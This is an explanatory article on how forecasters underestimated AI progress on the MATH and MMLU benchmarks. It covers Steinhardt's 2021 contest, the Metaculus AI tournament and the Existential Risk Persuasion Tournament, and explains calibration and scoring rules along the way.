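# How forecasters explained underpredicting AI benchmark progress, and whether their later forecasts improved

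## How benchmark forecasts are made and scored

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems on which researchers score AI systems, usually as a percentage correct. Because the problems are fixed and a program usually marks the answers, people can forecast a score that will exist by a known date. In 2021 and 2022, paid forecasters, AI researchers and generalists with good records on world events predicted the best scores for the following years. AI systems did far better on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, than most of these people expected. Several forecasters and organisers then published accounts of what had gone wrong, and some of them made new forecasts.

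### MATH and MMLU

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions, sorted into seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. A problem much like one in the dataset asks how many different pairs of marbles someone can take from a box holding one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles. Two yellows make one pair, and two different colours out of four make six more, so the answer is 7. The system has to produce the answer without options to choose from. A program then compares only the final answer with the stored one, treating 1/2 and 0.5 as the same.

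The best system in the 2021 paper scored 6.9%. Six university students each had an hour to try 20 of the problems by hand. One who disliked mathematics scored 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%.

MMLU is the broader and older test. Students collected its 15,908 multiple-choice questions, many of them from practice papers for real exams, in 57 subjects ranging from elementary mathematics to professional law (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*). A question in this style might ask how many chromosomes a human body cell contains and offer 23, 44, 46 and 92. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 got a real question of this kind wrong, answering 23, the number of pairs, with 97.5% confidence.

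Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and crowd workers hired online scored 34.5%. The benchmark's authors estimated, partly by educated guess, that experts in each subject would score about 89.8%. The paper's January 2021 revision also lists 48.9% for UnifiedQA, a smaller model that other researchers had trained on question-answering data.

Hendrycks and colleagues, who created the MATH benchmark, had reason to expect slow progress because increasing model size helped less on MATH than on most language tasks. A model with 15 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 6.9% instead of 5.4%. At that rate, each tenfold increase in size adds about 1.3 points, so gaining the remaining 33 points to reach 40% would take about 26 tenfold increases. This gives the paper's figure of around 10³⁵ parameters, compared with about 10¹¹ for GPT-3. Letting a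 model write out its solution before answering lowered the score from 6.9% to 5.3%. The researchers suspected that an early mistake led to errors in the rest of the solution.

They concluded that real progress would need "algorithmic improvements, rather than just scale". This claim about scale depended on the trend continuing, and they gave no date by which someone might find the improvements. Their conclusion supports a forecast of slow progress only if we assume that finding them would take years.

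The same group was less sure about MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues called it "unclear whether simply scaling up existing language models will solve the test", because a model ten times larger needs roughly five times the data and people have written little about the more esoteric subjects. But their own results also suggested that scaling could help, since the three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored no better than chance while the largest scored 43.9%. They also knew that top models had passed human performance on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, within a year, and that much the same had happened with its harder successor.

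### What a forecast contains

Forecasters usually predict the state of the art on a benchmark at a future date, meaning the best score that any eligible system has reported by then. Forecasting platforms ask them for a probability distribution, a curve that spreads 100% of their belief over the possible scores, because a single number wouldn't show how surprised they would be by a different score.

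A forecaster's median is the score that she thinks the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall below. If her 95th percentile for the MATH benchmark is a score of 20%, she thinks there is a 5% chance of a higher score. Her 90% interval runs from her 5th percentile to her 95th. A group's median forecast is the middle one of its members' forecasts.

Once the outcome is known, a forecaster can check where it fell on the forecast curve. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley machine-learning professor and co-author of the MATH and MMLU papers, did this for his own predictions of the mid-2023 scores. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th, both of which are unremarkable. A result at the 99th percentile would mean either bad luck or a bad forecast, and one question isn't enough to tell which.

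Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Measuring it takes many forecasts. Hypermind (2026), a company that runs prediction markets, checks its markets' calibration by grouping trades at similar prices across 1,141 markets and counting how often the outcomes occurred. If the markets are well calibrated, outcomes that traded at 67 out of 100 should have happened about 67% of the time.

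Nobody has 1,141 resolved questions about AI benchmarks. With four independent questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see two or more outcomes fall outside her 90% intervals about 5% of the time. Benchmark questions are far from independent, since one strong new model can raise several scores at once, so a few misses in the same year are weaker evidence of poor calibration than the same number of independent misses.

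*Why Care About Forecasting?*, a set of notes for a Berkeley course, cites a finding by Douglas Hubbard that most people become calibrated after about two hours of training. Steinhardt says the typical beginner's mistake is to make intervals too narrow.

### Who forecasts, and where

A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven record on short-run questions, usually about world events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report from the Forecasting Research Institute, applies the term mostly to people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The others were among the most accurate users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Some writers use the word more loosely for anyone with a strong forecasting record. A domain expert is someone organisers choose for knowledge of the subject,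 here AI, regardless of forecasting record.

Hypermind pays forecasters for accuracy. It grew out of an older prediction-market firm, which joined a large study of geopolitical forecasting called the Good Judgment Project in 2012, according to Hypermind's *Passionate about crowd forecasting and collective intelligence*. In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the probability. For Hypermind's benchmark questions, participants instead submitted probability distributions.

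Metaculus is an online platform where users enter probabilities or distributions directly and earn points. It also publishes a "community prediction", which its *Scores FAQ* defines as a time-weighted median of all the forecasts on a question. This aggregate is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasters, because their errors partly cancel.

### How a question resolves

Resolution means settling a forecasting question against the actual outcome, under rules that the organisers fix in advance. These rules matter for benchmarks because "the best score" is ambiguous. In the contest that Steinhardt commissioned in 2021, a MATH score counted if it appeared by 30 June of the year in question, in a paper or through a laboratory's official channels. The system did not have to be public, it could write out its working before answering, and its developers could train it in any way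 that didn't use the test problems. For MMLU, they could not train it specifically on the benchmark's data.

It is harder to decide whether scores achieved with tools should count. Soon after the June 2023 deadline, a reader pointed Steinhardt to a MATH score of 84.3% from a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, compared with the official figure of 69.6% for that June. Another commenter, who had helped collect the human scores, objected that the students had worked without calculators, as the original competitions require. The commenter added that a short script can solve some of the hardest problems by trying a thousand candidate answers. The same commenter had stated the restriction under an earlier Metaculus question, but Steinhardt's own question may not have included it.

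Training data caused a similar problem. In 2023, one method for choosing among a model's many attempted solutions added about ten points, but it did not count because its developers had trained it on data the rules prohibited. Such decisions about what counts can change the outcome by ten points or more, enough to move it into or out of a forecaster's 90% interval.

### Scoring a distribution

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The obvious rule, which awards the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, rewards exaggeration. *Scoring Rules*, Zhang and Ding's notes for the same Berkeley course, gives the example of someone who believes there is a 60% chance of snow. If she reports 60%, she expects 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points. If she reports 100%, she expects 0.60.

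A proper scoring rule removes that temptation. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a rule proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the distribution she believes, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score. The best-known example is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to the outcome. It is zero if that probability was 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero.

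Suppose a benchmark score has a true 5% chance of landing in some high range, and three forecasters put that chance at 1%, 5% and 10%.

| Probability given to the high range | Log score if it occurs | Log score if it does not | Expected score at a true chance of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | ln 0.01 = −4.6 | −0.01 | −0.24 |
| 5% | ln 0.05 = −3.0 | −0.05 | −0.20 |
| 10% | ln 0.10 = −2.3 | −0.11 | −0.22 |

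The forecaster who reports the true chance does best on average. The other two rows show the effect of a surprise. When the high range does not occur, the forecaster who gave it 1% outscores the one who gave it 10% by less than 0.1. When it does occur, she scores 2.3 lower than he does, which wipes out her advantage from about 24 questions without a surprise. Narrow distributions therefore score slightly better in years without a jump and much worse in a year with one.

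For a numeric question such as a MATH score, Metaculus applies the same logarithm to the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the actual outcome. The area under the curve is fixed, so a tall peak leaves little probability for the tails. Metaculus also adds a small constant to every curve so that no one can score minus infinity.

The penalty for a surprising outcome depends on the scoring rule, though. Zhang and Ding describe another strictly proper rule, the quadratic score, which is based on squared error, and they note that it is less sensitive at small probabilities. In the example above, it gives the first forecaster −1.96 and the third −1.62 when the high range occurs. To interpret a claim that one group "scored worse" than another on AI questions, readers need to know which rule the scorer used.

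### The share of the gain foreseen

Log scores are hard to compare across contests, and many published forecasts give only a median. A cruder measure, the share of the gain foreseen, needs only the score at the time of the forecast, the predicted score and the actual score. It is the predicted rise from the starting score divided by the actual rise. A share below 100% means the forecaster underpredicted progress.

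For MATH, the state of the art in mid-2021 was 6.9%. The forecasters in Steinhardt's contest predicted 12.7% for June 2022, and the outcome was 50.3%. So the share is

(12.7 − 6.9) / (50.3 − 6.9) = 5.8 / 43.4 ≈ 13%.

They expected improvement and foresaw about an eighth of it.

The measure ignores the width of the forecast. A forecaster with a median of 12.7% and a 95th percentile of 20% gets the same 13% as one with the same median and a 95th percentile of 55%, even though the first had nearly ruled out the actual result, which the second had allowed for. The measure also depends on the starting score. On MMLU, counting from GPT-3's 43.9% instead of UnifiedQA's 48.9% adds five points to both the predicted and the actual rise, which raises the measure for any forecast that expected some progress but too little.

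The more awkward limit is that scores cannot pass 100%. On the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), the best result by January 2025 was 94.8%. Someone who had predicted a perfect score in 2021 would have a share of only 106%, so gross overprediction barely shows on a nearly solved benchmark. MMLU had the same problem early. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 86.4%, compared with an estimated expert accuracy of 89.8%. When gains are small, the share is also sensitive to small forecast errors. If a benchmark goes from 90% to 95% and the forecast was 92%, the share is only 40%, although the forecast missed by just three points, compared with almost 38 for the 2022 MATH forecast.

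## The 2021 contest on MATH and MMLU

In 2021 Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley commissioned six forecasting questions about AI from Hypermind. Two were about the computing power that different countries and organisations would use, and the other four were about the state of the art on four benchmarks: MATH, MMLU, Something Something v2 and adversarial CIFAR-10. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in short video clips. Adversarial CIFAR-10 measures robustness in classifying images. An attacker slightly alters small pictures to make the system misclassify them, for example by mistaking a frog for a truck, and the score is the percentage of pictures that the system still classifies correctly.

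Each benchmark question had four deadlines, on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The contest opened in August 2021, and forecasters had until the end of September to enter a probability distribution for each deadline. Hypermind combined the entries into a crowd forecast. Prizes totaled $30,000 over the four years. Steinhardt put the number of participants at 60 to 70, but Eli Lifland, who entered the contest, reported in his *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022) that he came 70th of 146 in the ranking for 2022.

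### Forecasts that looked too high

Steinhardt first described the forecasts in *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting*, posted on his blog Bounded Regret on 18 August 2021. The crowd's median forecast for MATH was 12.7% for June 2022, rising to 21%, 31% and finally 52% for June 2025. Steinhardt thought these numbers were remarkably high. The record was then 6.9%, and he had expected the problems to stay hard for some time. He wasn't sure that his own range for 2025 would have reached 50%.

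He wrote that he would be "pretty impressed" by a system that solved more than half of the problems and "super-impressed" by one that solved 80%. If the trend in the crowd's forecasts continued, a system would solve 80% by about 2028. "This still just seems wild to me", he wrote, but "I assume the forecasters are right and not me."

Lifland predicted slower progress than the crowd on both MATH and MMLU, and he thought Steinhardt was giving too much weight to a contest that anyone could enter. The crowd forecast, which later became known for expecting too little progress, was more optimistic in 2021 than either Lifland or Steinhardt.

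### The results in June 2022

Steinhardt compared the forecasts with the results in early July 2022.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference in points | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Yes |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Yes |

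Two of the four results were above the crowd's 90% intervals. Both came from tests of language models, so the misses are not independent. Limits in Hypermind's interface may also have made some intervals narrower than the forecasters wanted.

The robustness benchmark was the only one on which progress fell short of the forecast. Steinhardt found this worrying, because it suggested that AI systems were becoming more capable quickly and safer slowly. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from a single benchmark, on which the result was less than four points below the forecast and within the crowd's interval.

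The size of the MATH miss depends heavily on when one result was published. Google released the 50.3% score on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. It came from Minerva, a language model that Google had trained further on technical writing. Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the crowd's first-year forecast of 12.7% would have been nearly six points too high.

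This argument doesn't justify the later forecasts. A forecaster who thought a jump to 50% was likely within the next year or two would have put the median for June 2023 well above 21%. The crowd didn't expect 50% until around June 2025, so it was wrong by about three years whether Minerva came out before or after the deadline.

The exact deadline hardly mattered on MMLU. Gopher, a language model from Google's sister company DeepMind, scored 60.0% in December 2021, a little over two months after the contest closed and already above the 57.1% forecast for June 2022. DeepMind's Chinchilla then reached 67.5% in March 2022, and any deadline in the next three months would have given the same result. From UnifiedQA's 48.9%, the crowd predicted (57.1 − 48.9) / (67.5 − 48.9) ≈ 44% of the gain, compared with 13% on MATH. The MMLU error was much smaller, but it is better evidence that the crowd had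 misjudged the general pace of language models, because it resulted from two releases rather than one.

Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the crowd, but nobody had registered predictions that could settle this. He based his suspicion on his own surprise in 2021 and his sense that he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. He also remembered someone dismissing MATH as pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. A year later, in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, he acknowledged that he had drawn his impression of expert views from informal hallway conversations. People may think harder when they have to write down a number, so those conversations may not show how well researchers would have forecast.

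### The MATH forecasts for 2023, 2024 and 2025

Steinhardt reviewed the June 2023 results that August, and there seems to be no later published review. His page on the discussion forum LessWrong lists none between then and March 2025. The Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) used the same June deadlines. It closed to new forecasts in June 2025 and was still unresolved that October. The 2024 and 2025 scores below are therefore the best candidates for the contest's results, but nobody has ruled on whether they meet its conditions.

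| Deadline | Crowd forecast from 2021 | Best score | Problems tested | Share of the gain foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Full MATH | 13% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | MATH-500 | 22% |
| June 2024 | 31% | About 91% (unofficial) | MATH, according to press reports | 29% |
| June 2025 | 52% | At least 94.8% (unofficial) | Probably MATH-500 | 51% |

The June 2023 score came from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), in which OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4 further on mathematical text and had it write many solutions to each problem. Taking the most common final answer gave a score of 69.6%. Using another model to choose among the solutions raised it to 78.2%. To train that model, people had labelled about 800,000 individual steps as right, wrong or neutral. The higher score did not count because the labelled solutions included answers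 to 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems.

Lightman and colleagues had used those 4,500 problems, so they could test their models only on the other 500. They had drawn the 500 at random, and their mix of subjects and difficulty levels resembles that of the full test. Researchers now call this subset MATH-500, and many developers report scores on it instead of on the full test. Some later comparisons of the 2021 forecasts with actual scores wrongly describe it as a selection of the hardest problems.

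A random sample does add some noise. At a score of 69.6% on 500 problems, the standard error is

√(0.696 × 0.304 / 500) ≈ 0.021,

or about two points. The same system could plausibly have scored anywhere from 66% to 74% on the full test. With a forecast of 21%, the difference between the two sets of problems has almost no effect on the verdict.

The method of answering made a larger difference. Google's *Gemini* report (December 2023) lists MATH scores of 53.2% for Gemini Ultra, then Google's largest model, and 52.9% for GPT-4, each with four worked examples in its prompt. Both scores are more than 16 points below the 69.6% record from six months earlier, which relied on extra training and a vote over many attempts. The contest asked for the best score by any permitted method, so 69.6% was the right number for resolving it. But even Gemini Ultra's 53.2% was higher than the crowd's forecast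 for June 2025.

For June 2024, the leading candidate is a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Google trained specially for mathematics. Google described it in a technical report, according to Wccftech's *Google's Special Secret A.I. Model Is Likely To Beat You*, and publication through a company's official channel would satisfy one of the contest's conditions. Inspire2Rise, a technology site, reports that the model scored 91% on MATH, and 80.6% with a single attempt at each problem. Even the lower score is almost 50 points above the forecast of 31%. Steinhardt, extending the crowd's trend, had associated that level with 2028.

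The best MATH score by June 2025 was at least 94.8%, the figure at which Barnett's question about the best score before 2025 resolved. The crowd's range for June 2025 had been roughly 40% to 60%. The 94.8% score probably belongs to OpenAI's o1, which *Stephen McAleese's Shortform* (2024) puts at about 95% in September 2024. *HARP* (2024), which introduces another set of competition problems, notes that the published o1 scores are for MATH-500. It gives 86.5% on MATH itself for the regular Gemini 1.5 Pro. The best MATH-500 scores rose further in 2025, to at least 97.3%.

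All four forecasts date from 2021, so the rise in the share of the gain foreseen, from 13% to 51% over the four deadlines, doesn't show that forecasting improved. Measured in points, the error grew from 38 in 2022 to about 60 in 2024, and it shrank in 2025 only because scores were nearing the maximum. The crowd's median forecast for 2025 was 52%, so it recognised that MATH might become much easier for AI systems within four years. But it expected progress to speed up, with yearly gains of about 6, 8, 10 and 21 points. The actual gains were about 43, 19, 21 and 4, with most of the improvement coming at the beginning of the period.

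MMLU scores approached their ceiling over the same period. GPT-4's 86.4% was the record in June 2023, and by December Gemini Ultra had become the first model to reach human-expert level, according to *Gemini*. The Decoder's *Gemini 1.5 Pro is now the most capable LLM on the market* reports 91.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024, using a majority vote over several answers. With five examples in the prompt and no vote, the same model scored 85.9%. The choice of method therefore made a difference of almost six points on MMLU too, when the lower score was fewer than fifteen points from the maximum.

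### Whether forecasters underpredicted AI progress in general

MATH and MMLU may be unusual cases that people remember because the forecasts failed so badly. A broader test comes from a tournament that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned in 2019. Metaculus ran it with prize money, and Hypermind also ran the same questions, under a contract for which Open Philanthropy recommended $121,124. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the Metaculus forecasts. Of the 111 questions, 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023.

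Besides benchmarks, the tournament had questions about computing hardware, such as the combined power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, about how many papers researchers would post in a given branch of machine learning, and about economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies. The time between a question's opening and its deadline ranged from six months to more than six years.

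Prieto checked for bias by calculating the percentile of the crowd's final forecast at which each question's outcome fell. He first reversed the questions on which a lower number meant faster progress. An even spread of percentiles would indicate no bias, while a cluster in the upper half would mean that the crowd tended to underpredict progress.

Across all 69 questions, the outcomes were spread evenly enough that he detected no bias. When he separated the questions by subject, he found that the crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated both the growth of computing power and the number of papers. It had also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but chance could explain that error. The overestimates and underestimates roughly cancelled out in the total, so the lack of overall bias doesn't show that the forecasts for each subject were sound.

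This extends the finding from Steinhardt's contest to other benchmarks and a different group of forecasters. It also limits the finding, since forecasters who underestimated AI systems on tests expected too much elsewhere. Prieto says the pattern would fit a world in which AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its practical effects and the attention it receives lag behind.

He then gives reasons to doubt that reading. The supercomputers in the hardware questions mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest have no graphics processors, the chips developers usually use to train AI, so slower growth there is weak evidence about AI. The number of papers posted over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of research. Lifland, who finished 15th in the tournament, believes he forgot to allow for seasonal swings when he forecast paper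 counts. If such mistakes were common, the overestimates may reflect trouble with a particular kind of data rather than too much faith in AI.

The crowd's accuracy was also poor. Its average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numeric questions on Metaculus. On this scale, a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero, and about 70% of the crowd's forecasts did better than that. Prieto suggests that the AI questions may have been harder than usual or may have attracted less careful work, despite the prizes. The comparison with other questions is rough, because an even spread is easier to beat when a question allows a very wide range.

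Questions with more forecasters did not get better scores, at least between about 25 and 100 forecasters per question, and forecasts made two years ahead were not clearly worse than those made less than a year ahead. Prieto could not find a common cause for the largest misses, which included questions on text and image benchmarks, computing and the economy. In none of them did a record-breaking paper appear right at the deadline, as one did for MATH in June 2022, which makes it harder to attribute the general underprediction of benchmarks to unlucky timing.

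In July 2021, a month before Steinhardt's contest opened, an analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus found inconclusive signs that the community had expected more progress than occurred. A forecaster who consulted that record then would have had no reason to raise her estimates. Lifland cited the analysis in *Personal forecasting retrospective* when a reader suggested that the misses on MATH and MMLU should make people expect human-level AI sooner. He considered the two benchmarks more relevant than the average Metaculus question on AI, but not by enough to strongly outweigh the earlier finding.

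Prieto's own results are newer and, unlike the pooled figures, separate benchmarks from everything else. He warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked them. Most of the questions had deadlines that fell before ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out or only shortly afterwards, and he thought the period before those releases felt qualitatively different from mid-2023. The overestimates of economic effects date from a time when few people outside the field were using language models at all.

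## The AI questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Anyone could enter the 2021 contest, so its results don't show how well AI specialists or proven forecasters would have done on MATH and MMLU. Both groups forecast the same benchmarks in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It was organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting and how to improve it. The tournament's main subject was the risk of a global catastrophe by 2100, but the organisers added shorter-run questions, some about AI, to check the participants' accuracy within a few years.

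### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but these totals are evidently swapped, because a table Hadshar published on AI risk shows 88 superforecasters answering a single question.

The superforecasters had earned that label in Good Judgment Project tournaments. The experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or general catastrophic risk. Two analysts sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common.

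On the AI questions, "domain experts" means only the AI specialists. Only about 30 of them answered the question about an AI catastrophe, nine gave a date for the arrival of advanced AI, and five answered another question about human-level AI. If as few answered the benchmark questions as answered the last two, one or two unusual forecasts could have noticeably shifted the experts' results.

Participants went through four stages. They first made their own forecasts and wrote down their reasons, then discussed them in teams and revised them, and each team wrote a summary of the main arguments. The organisers rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

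Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay the forecaster, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast, and those who came closest got the best scores. The organisers didn't need this method for the benchmark forecasts for 2024, because they could wait for the actual results.

Attempts at persuasion changed few participants' minds, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). A reader of the full report pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

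### The MATH forecasts before and after Minerva

Minerva raised the best MATH score from about 7% to 50.3% close to the deadline for the tournament's first stage. Participants submitted their first forecasts around July, so only some of them knew about Minerva.

In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%. This gave AI systems a 5% chance of scoring, within about two years, more than five points above the result Google had just announced for its Minerva model. Steinhardt, who examined the tournament's benchmark forecasts in his August 2023 review, attributed the low number to the superforecasters' failure to foresee Minerva. He thought some of them might have run out of time, but he took the number as a sign of poor intuitions about AI. The AI experts' first forecasts were much higher, but Steinhardt noted that they may have heard about Minerva before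 submitting them.

He could not score the final forecasts in 2023, because the tournament had asked only about 2024 and 2030. As a substitute for the 2024 results, he used Metaculus users' forecasts from August 2023, which had medians of 88.9% for MATH and 90.2% for MMLU. He looked up the probability those users gave to the 2024 score exceeding each group's 95th percentile. If they had agreed with a group's 95th percentile, that probability would have been about 5%.

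| Benchmark | Chance of exceeding the superforecasters' 95th percentile | Chance of exceeding the AI experts' 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 25% | 15% |
| MMLU | 50% | 30% |

Steinhardt concluded that the superforecasters had probably underpredicted progress systematically. He thought the AI experts had better medians but were probably overconfident about the extremes. He judged both groups against Metaculus forecasters, who had an extra year of information, including GPT-4's results. He defended this comparison by arguing that Metaculus had done well on the 2023 questions, and that people forecasting two years ahead should allow for current trends continuing for at least one of those years.

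The superforecasters' 95th percentile for the MATH score was 55% in the first stage. His figures imply that it was above 88.9% in their final forecast, about three months later, because Metaculus users gave a 50% chance to a score above 88.9% but only a 25% chance to one above the superforecasters' final 95th percentile. A published result had raised this forecast by more than 30 percentage points, although argument changed few minds in the tournament.

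Some participants had also learned from the 2021 contest. In the final stage, one noted that the contest's forecast for MATH had been too low and wrote, "I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress". The group's final forecast for MATH was still too low. Participants could infer from the earlier error that they should forecast faster progress, but one year's error on one benchmark gave them little basis for estimating how much faster.

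### The probabilities given to the results

By 2025 the institute could compare the forecasts with the outcomes. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports the probability that each group had given to the result on four AI questions. Three were about the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. QuALITY consists of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The fourth question was about when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best secondary-school students.

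A probability for "the result" on a benchmark most naturally means the probability of the actual score or anything higher. Forecasts cover a continuous range of scores, so the chance of any exact score, such as 91.37%, is close to zero. For the Olympiad, "the result" most naturally means a gold medal in 2025 or earlier.

The AI experts' final forecast for MATH in 2024 had a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%. To find the probability it gave to a score of at least 90%, one has to fill in the curve between those two points. A score of 90% lies two-thirds of the way from 80% to 95%. If the percentiles rise evenly over that range, it falls at percentile

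50 + ⅔ × 45 = 80,

which leaves a 20% chance of a score of 90% or more.

The institute reports 21.4% for this group. The best MATH score by January 2025 was 94.8%, and the same calculation gives that result a probability of only about 6%. The institute may have resolved the question at a lower score or averaged the probabilities of individual experts, some of whom thought very high scores were more likely.

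| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' probability as a multiple of the superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

On all four questions, both groups expected less progress than occurred, but the experts' errors on the benchmarks were not extreme. If their probabilities came from a single forecaster, the results would fall at about the 79th, 75th and 57th percentiles of that forecaster's predictions. A well-calibrated forecaster gets results like these fairly often, especially when the questions are as closely related as these. The AI experts may have been slightly too pessimistic about progress, or they may have been well calibrated in a period when AI did better than average.

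The superforecasters' record is harder to attribute to chance. They gave three of the four outcomes a probability of less than 10% each. If the questions were independent, this would happen to a well-calibrated forecaster about 0.4% of the time, but they are related, so the true figure is higher. Even so, the benchmark results fell inside the superforecasters' 90% intervals, at about the 80th to 93rd percentiles. In the 2021 contest, results on both MATH and MMLU had fallen outside the crowd's intervals within a year, though the crowd had made its forecasts before Minerva and Chinchilla.

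The Olympiad result surprised both groups the most. MATH requires only a final answer, while Olympiad contestants have to write full proofs for six much harder problems. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six, enough for a gold medal. The superforecasters had put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 at about one in 43, and the AI experts at about one in 12.

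Forecasters predicting scores on the MATH benchmark could start from Minerva's recent result. But in 2022 no AI system had come near a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so for that question they had to guess how long it would take AI to get from short competition answers to original proofs. That may be why both groups did worst on the Olympiad question, although the Forecasting Research Institute doesn't say so.

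### Accuracy on all 38 resolved questions

Over all 38 resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields, although the AI results alone suggest that the experts were better forecasters. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), which chance could explain. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so the task did separate good forecasters from poor ones.

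The questions on climate technology help explain why the experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but not overall. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 tonnes and the experts' was 600,000.

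In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made the AI experts more accurate and the climate experts less accurate. The AI specialists may have known something useful about language models, or they may have shared a general tendency among experts to expect a lot from their own field. Four related AI questions aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

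#### Simple rules

The institute also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither. The median of many participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. This was probably enough to beat the no-change rule (though the evidence is weak) but not the trend rule.

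The institute's explanation is that many of the 38 questions were about rare events that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly. Neither description fits AI benchmarks in 2022. On MATH, the no-change rule would have predicted 50.3% for mid-2024, about 41 points below the unofficial record of about 91%. On MMLU, it would have predicted 67.5%, about 24 points below the 91.7% that Gemini 1.5 Pro had reached by then. For the Olympiad, it would have predicted no gold medal.

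Extrapolating the recent trend would have predicted the two benchmarks much better, but only after Minerva's release. Between mid-2021 and mid-2022, the record rose by 43.4 points on MATH and 18.6 on MMLU. Two more years at those rates would take both scores past 100%, so a sensible extrapolation would be capped at 100%, which is about nine points too high on MATH and eight on MMLU. The AI experts' median for MATH was about 11 points too low.

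This success depends heavily on the date. In mid-June 2022 the MATH record had hardly risen for more than a year, and the same rule would have predicted a score of about 7% for 2024. Two weeks later it would have predicted 100%. A rule whose prediction changes this much after one new result is a poor guide, even though the second prediction was fairly close. There was no series of AI results to extend for the Olympiad.

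Combining forecasts cancels errors only if some forecasts are too high and others are too low. When most of a group underestimates AI progress, the group's median will be too low as well.

#### Accuracy and views on long-run risk

The organisers hoped that accuracy on short-run questions would show whose views about the distant future deserve more trust. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the AI experts' was 3%. The AI experts did better on the benchmarks, which could be taken as a reason to give their estimate of the risk more weight.

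The institute found no support for this in the 38 questions. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. But the accuracy scores combine AI questions with climate, nuclear and biological ones, so they don't show whether the people who forecast AI benchmarks well also had distinctive views about AI risk.

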